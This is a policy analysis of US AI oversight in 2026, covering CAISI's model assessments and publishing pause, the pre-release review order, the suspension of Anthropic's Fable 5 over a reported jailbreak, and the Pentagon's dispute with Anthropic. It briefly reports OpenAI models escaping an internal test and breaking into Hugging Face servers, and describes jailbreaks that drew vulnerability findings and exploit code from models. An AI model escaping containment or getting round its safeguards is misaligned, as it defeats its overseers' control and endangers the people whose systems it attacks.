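Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's own software test. Public benchmarks such as SWE-Bench Verified can end up in a model's training data, which inflates the score. CAISI keeps PortBench private so that developers can't train on it, even by accident. A government that only repeated the developers' tests would miss this inflation.

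To rank models that didn't all take the same tests, CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates how hard each task is and how able each model is. A model that scores 400 points higher on the resulting scale has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the weaker model has an even chance, the stronger one will solve it about 91% of the time. By this measure GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

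GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building an attack. CAISI suggests that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with hacking when the request doesn't sound malicious.

Six days after releasing that assessment, CAISI published another with UK AISI, on Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had made the model available on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July, so the results, published on 23 July, came out just before anybody could download it. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the testers had the model attack a simulated company network, where a full attack involves 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and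 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders and a planted route in, so completing the attack wouldn't show that the model could break into a well-defended company.

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32%. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. GLM-5.2's score on this benchmark is listed as 24% on the same page, but it was 21.4% in CAISI's own earlier assessment. Scores depend on how testers set up the model, and this gap doesn't change the ranking.

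### What CAISI stopped publishing

On 9 June 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration put Executive Order 14409 into effect. The officials behind the pause, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, worried that criminals or terrorists could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would go on testing and sharing its results inside the government. Gizmodo summarised the *Journal*'s story in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

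CAISI kept publishing some work after the order, although an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November said it had "stopped publishing its research". Its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 appeared in July. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) mentions CAISI's 17 September assessment of Z.ai's next model. In November CAISI asked for public comments on draft guidance about measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Either officials relaxed the pause for Chinese models and general guidance, or it never covered them. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI.

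In 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. The GLM-5.2 assessment includes no comparable finding on political bias, although the AI Action Plan tells CAISI to study such bias in Chinese models and to publish evaluations where appropriate.

Full reports on American models are also missing, and that gap is more serious for oversight of the laboratories. The June order can't be the only reason, because NIST's list of CAISI's releases appears to include no report devoted to an American model after the joint pre-release test with UK AISI, which dates from before the renaming of June 2025. CAISI does publish American scores when it needs something to compare a Chinese model with, which is how the public learned in July that Mythos Preview got 57.2% on ExploitBench with its filters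 off. But the public doesn't see what CAISI told Anthropic about Mythos or whether Anthropic acted on it.

The evidence suggests that the laboratories did not ask for the silence. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before the order became public. Carpenter and Moss require evidence of intent and action by the industry before calling something capture, and so far the visible action has come from White House officials, who cited security. Security can justify withholding the details of an attack, but it is a weaker reason for withholding a summary or a score.

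Members of both parties have objected. The Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, on 26 June. Budd (2026) supports a role for the National Security Agency but asks them to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible, partly because its reports help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked Lutnick to reply by 1 September, justifying the halt, the missing web page and the turnover of directors. Khanna (2026) is also mostly about China. Neither letter asks specifically what CAISI has found in American models, information that only the agreements can provide.

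### Who runs CAISI

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became CAISI's director. The White House removed him four days later. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Kwak's work on cultural capture provides a reasonable argument against putting a laboratory's former employee in charge of testing it. But if the White House removed Burns because it disliked Anthropic, it was punishing the company through the body that is supposed to judge it impartially.

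Chris Fall replaced Burns and resigned three months later, in July. Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, reports that nobody gave a reason. Khanna's letter calls the departure a resignation in one place and elsewhere cites public reporting that the White House ousted Fall. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, has been acting director since then, and CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

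Control had started to shift before Fall left. Reuters relayed a report by the news site The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI about six months before October, which would have been around when Burns was removed. Under the October plan, three senior CAISI officials would report to the same two men. A White House official explained that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. In November, the Associated Press cited two anonymous former officials in describing a request to report informally to the White House. The Information also relied on unnamed officials, so the exact arrangement is uncertain.

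There is a reasonable case for a closer link, because an independent finding does little to protect the public if it reaches nobody with power. According to Transformer, the June decision about Anthropic's models came out of a struggle among people who had influence with the president, and CAISI had only a marginal role. In Britain, UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer thinks that institute has more influence across its government than CAISI has.

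However, Cairncross would be supervising the people he had helped to silence. The White House also has a political interest in the laboratories looking cooperative, because it asked them in September to join a voluntary safety pact. A bad test result would embarrass the White House as well as the laboratories. An informal reporting line makes it harder to detect whether somebody has softened a finding, because a congressional committee would have fewer documents to request.

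So far the losses are better documented than the gains. The removal of Burns and the publishing order have happened, while people are still hoping for more influence and money. But both losses came before the October plan, when CAISI still formally reported to the Commerce Department. Being in the department did little to protect CAISI, and cancelling the plan wouldn't give it much protection either.

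### Ten million dollars or fifteen

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because some include a federal loan. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and the Associated Press uses that figure. IFP, a think tank that argues for a larger CAISI, also counts a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to government technology. The loan covers two years, so IFP adds half of it to each year's budget, for a total of $15 million in 2026. The same difference explains why the Associated Press says UK AISI has about eight times as much money as CAISI, while Transformer says almost six.

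Both figures are reasonable for 2026, but the loan covered only the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, and the latter ended on 30 September. Unless Congress has since provided more money, $10 million is the better estimate of the funding CAISI can count on now.

IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that price, $10 million pays for 28 people but no computers. Much of the work is hard to speed up, because evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's output to see whether it really solved a task or failed because the question was faulty. IFP thinks CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan, and $26 million for a minimal version. The president's budget request for 2027 includes $27 million for CAISI, close to the minimal figure. The administration drew up the request before Anthropic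 announced Mythos in April 2026, so it isn't evidence that CAISI's closer link with the White House has brought in money.

IFP also supports the EPIC Act, a bill to create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could help pay for projects at NIST, including CAISI's. This would ease the funding shortage, but laboratories could then help fund the people who test them. Congress would have to write strict rules about who can give and for what.

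### Putting the centre into law

No statute sets out CAISI's responsibilities, so an administration can easily sideline it. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee worked through in the last week of June 2026, would write CAISI's current functions into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Some members wanted to authorise more money, but House rules stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the bill would let CAISI do roughly what it does now, a little better and a little more of it.

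A more ambitious proposal is the Great American AI Act, drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would authorise $100 million and move CAISI out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would license and oversee private organisations that audit frontier models. Laboratories would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft would also override state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept, which all but ended its chances in the current Congress. Its sponsors have since tried to pass parts of it separately.

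Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, State or War because the Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth. Congress had a similar worry when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. A move would deal with the conflict between promoting an industry and testing it, but a president could still replace the centre's director in any of these departments unless Congress restricted that power.

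In July 2026 the Great American AI Act was still a draft that nobody had introduced, and the AI Security and Innovation Act had not become law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters would have to reintroduce any bill it hasn't passed by then.

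## Pre-release review and the suspension of two Claude models in June 2026

Until the spring of 2026, the Trump administration mostly wanted AI companies to move fast and beat China. Axios described the administration's turn toward testing that May as a sharp change. The main cause was Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April that could exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications without human help. Anthropic kept it off general sale but shared it through a programme called Project Glasswing with about 50 organisations, which used it to find and patch flaws in their own software.

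The White House soon wanted a say in who got the model. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that officials objected when Anthropic planned to give another 70 organisations access. They cited national security, but they also worried, as a customer would, that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve both its existing Mythos users and the government.

Around the end of April, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director met technology companies and their trade groups to discuss models like Mythos. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) describes one plan from those weeks for the Pentagon to test the models that federal, state and local governments use. The president instead chose a broader but voluntary scheme.

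### The order of 2 June

A May draft of the order gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer could release it to other trusted partners. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days. President Trump rejected the draft, and the version he signed on 2 June allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). CBS News and Axios reported, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the presidential adviser David Sacks lobbied Trump directly before he withdrew the draft. The White House has not confirmed this.

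If that report is right, the industry acted and policy shifted in its favor, which would meet part of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The rest of the standard requires an argument that the public needed the other 60 days. Anderljung and colleagues' recommendation of six months would support that argument, though they were writing before companies released new frontier models every few weeks or months.

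The text of Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three bodies 60 days to design the review: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency of the Department of Homeland Security. The process has several steps.

1. The agencies develop a classified set of tests that measure how well AI models can hack.
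2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order contains no definition of the term.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure such as power grids.

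The tests in the first step cover only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a biological weapon could fall outside the review. The order gives CAISI no role of its own. The agencies in charge only have to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST.

The order rules out using this review to create a mandatory licence for AI models. It also gives nobody a right to sue, including companies that think the reviewers treated them unfairly. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order provides no new funding and warns that a voluntary review will have gaps if major developers stay out, if officials define "covered" narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

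In a memorandum signed three days later, Trump told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA would therefore be judging models that its own analysts were supposed to adopt.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, while the agencies were still designing the review, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get past Fable's safeguards. It says none of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

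Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service sells Anthropic's models, used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Amazon reportedly shared these findings with the administration, which then became worried about China's access to the model, according to RANE's *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026).

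At 5:21 on the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive requiring it to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

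The directive didn't describe the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in the Amazon report, and several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

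Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government also had the report and could have run the same comparison, and it doesn't seem to have published anything that contradicts the result. However, Amazon's researchers showed only some of what their method could extract from Fable 5, and a more determined attacker might have used it to get more than Haiku 4.5 could provide.

The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, which makes sense if officials trusted the organisations that would use it. In a vague public explanation, Lutnick wrote that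 the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

### What Anthropic gave in return

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. But it also blocks more of the harmless requests people make when writing and debugging ordinary software.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists four commitments Anthropic made to the government. Anthropic would give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and assign its own engineers to help test them. It would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and show them its misuse reports before publication. It would provide joint research teams and a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing. It would also work toward a voluntary industry standard. Commerce has not said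 which of these it demanded, and Anthropic describes them as a mixture of existing work and new proposals.

Together, the commitments would considerably improve the government's access and capacity. They could also make testers more dependent on Anthropic, since testers who need its computers and engineers have more to lose from a dispute.

CAISI's tests before the directive seem to have had little influence on it. Afterwards CAISI tested Fable's old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that both sets are "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own experts thought highly of safeguards that the government had just treated as inadequate. But Anthropic's statement is the only public evidence of CAISI's opinion, because officials had paused CAISI's public reports.

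### Whether using a model is an export

Export controls are meant to keep sensitive goods and know-how from reaching certain foreigners. The directive was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce can use to tell one company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation meant to keep American items from the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

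The regulation fits badly because the licence requirement covered foreigners from every country and the letter named no military use. A more basic problem is that a person who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is considering a bill that would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters don't think the department already has that power.

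The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers that Commerce might reply that access to a model may give away some of the technology, because a rival can ask the model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this, a practice known as distillation. The essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Under the export rules, a company in the United States can give a foreigner there the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer could laboriously work out the source code from it.

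That comparison is less persuasive if distillation is much easier than reconstructing source code. Mayer Brown also accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for its fears about foreign military intelligence, but objects that nobody had used such fears to justify a worldwide licence requirement before.

No court settled the dispute over the directive. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada who used Fable 5, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the directive (The Next Web, 2026). The company dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company.

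On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions. Among other things, they asked what technical evidence Commerce had, whether it had tested other models against the same standard, who could decide to restore access, and whether it had followed the notice process that the 2018 act requires before Commerce controls an emerging technology. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) requested answers by 26 June, with a classified briefing if necessary. Commerce doesn't appear to have published a reply.

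### GPT-5.6 and a request that was hard to refuse

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. It showed the government what the model could do and, at the government's request, released it on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports the request. OpenAI called the limit a "short-term step" and expected to release the model more widely within weeks.

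OpenAI might have agreed anyway, just as Anthropic had chosen a limited release for Mythos Preview without being ordered to. But two weeks earlier the same government had shut down a competitor's best model in an evening, and OpenAI almost certainly remembered that when officials asked for its cooperation.

At about the same time, officials were pressing Meta to join the voluntary review, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026).

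The government doesn't seem to have published any decision approving GPT-5.6 for general release, so outsiders can't tell which tests the model passed or whether officials just had no objections left. By September OpenAI had moved on to a newer model, Astra.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, White House staff presented the framework to those three companies and to Meta, Nvidia and others. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The White House hasn't published a list of participants.

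Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They described a covered model as a closed one, meaning that outsiders can't download it, with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review, and they encouraged companies to send versions close to the final product. Most of these details concern how a model would be guarded while the government has it, and very little is known about how officials would judge it.

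The framework doesn't cover open models, and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 showed that the best of them are only some months behind closed ones. Reviewing closed models can give defenders those months to patch their software, but it can't permanently keep attackers from getting the same ability.

The hacking tests and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself isn't. A White House official told Axios in August that this didn't mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone. Companies outside the meeting may decline to join a review they know little about, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued four agencies on 1 September for the framework's text, the participants' names and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. It did not seek the classified tests in its complaint,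 *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026).

Eight days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), signed by more than two dozen groups from the left and right, asked Trump to publish the framework. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy later that month, but by early November it had refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework still appears to be unpublished.

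Companies have sometimes been more open. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and two outside research groups published their own analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts. Protect Democracy points out that researchers working on this kind of failure can't find out whether the government's review tests for it.

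### The case for acting first

Officials learned of a possible hole in the safeguards of a model that had been on sale for three days. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Congress couldn't have passed a law in time, and publishing the details of the jailbreak would have helped attackers. Acting unnecessarily would mainly have annoyed Anthropic and its customers, but a mistaken decision to wait might have allowed an attack on a hospital or a bank.

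That reasoning can justify acting on weak evidence. Suppose a suspension does harm C, an attack would do harm H, and the suspension lowers the chance of an attack by p. The suspension is worthwhile when pH is greater than C. Even if p is only 1%, the suspension is worthwhile if the attack would do more than 100 times as much harm. But if attackers could do the same thing with GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, p is close to zero, however harmful the attack would be. The suspension also harmed security, because organisations had been using Mythos 5 for defence.

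The decision depended on whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere. Officials may not have known this on the evening of 12 June. Testers could have checked it, and a good one could probably have learned a lot in a few days, but the suspension lasted 18 days.

The directive may also have made companies more willing to cooperate. Within eight weeks OpenAI had accepted a limited release, Anthropic had promised more access, and the companies at the White House meeting had agreed to the framework. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect a believable threat to make persuasion work better. Some of this would have happened anyway, because Anthropic had been working with officials on the approach behind the order since the spring.

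### The case against

The threat of a penalty encourages good behaviour only if companies can avoid the penalty by behaving well. Anthropic let government testers examine Fable 5 before launch, and the model was still suspended three days later. The repeated game from the discussion of capture can show why this matters. In that game, the regulator had to catch at least 25% of evasions to deter them, given payoffs of 3 a year for complying, 5 for evading and 1 once caught, and a discount factor (d) of 0.8.

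Now add a chance r that each year the regulator punishes a firm that did comply. Being punished for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5. If V is the value of always complying, then

V = 3 + 0.8[5r + (1 − r)V]

Evading once and complying afterwards is worth

5 + 0.8[5q + (1 − q)V]

where q is the chance of punishment after an evasion. Setting V to be at least as large as this and simplifying gives

q ≥ 0.25 + 2r

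If the regulator wrongly punishes a complying firm 10% of the time, it has to catch 45% of evasions instead of 25%. Once the wrongful punishment rate passes 37.5%, no detection rate is high enough. An 18-day suspension is much milder than a permanent penalty, so these numbers only illustrate how mistakes weaken a threat.

They also discourage people from reporting problems. Anthropic had publicly described how well Mythos could hack, and Amazon's report led to the shutdown of a model that Amazon sells. A company that finds the next jailbreak may tell the developer privately, or describe a serious flaw as minor.

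Anthropic argued that the government would essentially halt new releases across the industry if it recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic has since started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating jailbreaks. The proposed scale has four criteria: how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon method would score low on at least the first criterion. Officials could use such a scale to assess a reported jailbreak, but unless CAISI or another public body develops its own, the companies would be writing the standard for when the government should act against them.

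Without a standard, influence with the president matters more, as it did in Transformer's account of the June decision. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) warns of favouritism and retaliation. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how it could use the company's models. No public evidence shows that this dispute caused the directive, but Commerce can't easily disprove the suspicion that it did, because it did not disclose its reasons.

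The government had the power to make a laboratory act, which it lacks under voluntary testing agreements. But the suspension was poor oversight. The evidence was a company's report that the public hasn't seen, officials published no standard, and the only known lawsuit ended before a judge could rule. Anthropic said on the day of the directive that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Such a law could still allow a shutdown within 90 minutes, as long as it required the government to give the company written reasons within a few days and defend them before someone independent. The order would lapse if the government failed to do so. No court has ruled against the June letter, and Commerce could send another on the same grounds.

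## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over terms of use

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began as a contract disagreement. The Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for anything the law allows, but Anthropic wanted to prohibit two uses. In March 2026 the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Courts have since struck down one label and upheld the other.

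### What each side got from the contracts

In July 2025 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Around the same time it announced agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI, each with the same ceiling. These are small sums for companies that spend billions on computing, but the agreements give them access to a market that is hard to enter. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get its Top Secret clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which contains the fullest public account of the dispute.

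The department got models adapted to its work. National security users have had Claude Gov since March 2025, and by January 2026 their terms of use allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations with Claude. The commercial version can be awkward for government work; in 2025 it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

As a customer, the department also has a power that CAISI lacks, because each new Claude model stays off its systems until the department and its cloud providers have tested and approved it. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, but they are designed to show whether a model suits the department, and the department doesn't appear to publish the results.

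Once the model was installed, Anthropic couldn't read the department's prompts, change the model or switch it off. It could write limits into the contract, but it had no technical way to enforce them.

### The two excluded uses

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

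The department's best argument is that democratic institutions should set the limits on the military. Congress and the courts decide how it may fight and whom it may watch, and voters can remove the people in charge but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If every supplier added its own prohibitions, the rules for a military operation would depend on whose software the army had bought. Someone also has to interpret contract terms, perhaps quickly. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, makes a similar argument about operational uncertainty in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026).

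Anthropic objected to the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare mostly on technical grounds, saying Claude couldn't yet do it reliably. Declining to support that use doesn't put Anthropic in command of military operations, just as a manufacturer that won't certify a helicopter for a heavy load doesn't take command of the flight. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that restricting use to what is lawful is a weak limit, because existing law didn't anticipate what AI can do with information about Americans. In its public refusal on 26 February, Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions and said it had never objected to a particular operation.

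The surveillance argument is harder to defend as a supplier's technical judgment. Anthropic might eventually build a model reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but its objection to surveillance is partly about what the law should forbid, which Congress normally decides. Still, a company can decline to sell something for moral reasons, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

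Under both positions, the department could therefore buy from another company. The lawsuits concerned what else the government could do to a supplier that refused.

### From an ultimatum to a blacklist

Before the break, a senior official told Axios that the administration would make sure Anthropic would "pay a price", according to Scientific American. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

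Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. That wording would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for purposes unrelated to their military work, such as a chatbot on their website.

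The department put its justification in writing afterwards. Michael signed a four-page memo on 2 March, and Hegseth made the formal determination the next day. The memo's complaints were that Anthropic's terms restricted the department more than the law did, that the company wanted a role in approving operations, that it had become hostile in the press, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The company had reportedly asked Palantir, a defence contractor, about Claude's part in the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

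On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of its designation the same day.

### Rivals and their staff

Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. On 27 February, as the government was cutting ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. In an internal memo, Amodei called that deal's safety arrangements "safety theater". After the memo leaked, Anthropic published an apology from him.

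Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professionals from debating AI's risks.

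Trade associations also supported Anthropic, but the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists no rival laboratory under its own name among the company's supporters. Rival laboratories may have feared the same treatment or wanted the Pentagon's business.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

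| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court for the District of Columbia |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocks the designation for now | 8 April: refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: sets the designation aside | 25 September: upholds the designation, 2–1 |

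In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and punished it without a prior hearing. She also found that the company didn't fit the legal definition of a risk, because Congress had aimed section 3252 at covert sabotage and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) had noted in its March injunction that no domestic company had received this designation before.

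The procedure was also defective. The department's rules require a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The law requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered, but Hegseth discussed none in his letters.

The appeals court in Washington ruled the other way under the 2018 law. Its majority held that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length. Although Anthropic has no kill switch, it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the department can't use an old version for ever. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that a future Claude would refuse a task the department considered lawful. It also found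 the lack of advance notice harmless, because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and did not change Hegseth's mind.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as covering deliberate and deceptive subversion, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The courts split partly because they applied laws with different definitions, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin concluded that Anthropic's public criticism drove the punishment, while the appeals court attributed it to the company's refusal to accept a contract term.

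There is good evidence for both explanations. Anthropic's refusal probably triggered the punishment, and its criticism probably made it harsher. Hegseth tied the designation to the contract term in his ultimatum. But the government later told Lin's court that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, and Lin took this as a concession that accepting the term on 27 February wouldn't have spared the company. The refusal alone also doesn't explain why the president banned Claude at agencies with no national security role, or why Michael complained about the press in his memo.

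Soon after Lin's August ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*). The designation under the 2018 law was indeed still in force. The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, according to Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic from the wider ban on federal use and from Hegseth's ban on doing business with military contractors.

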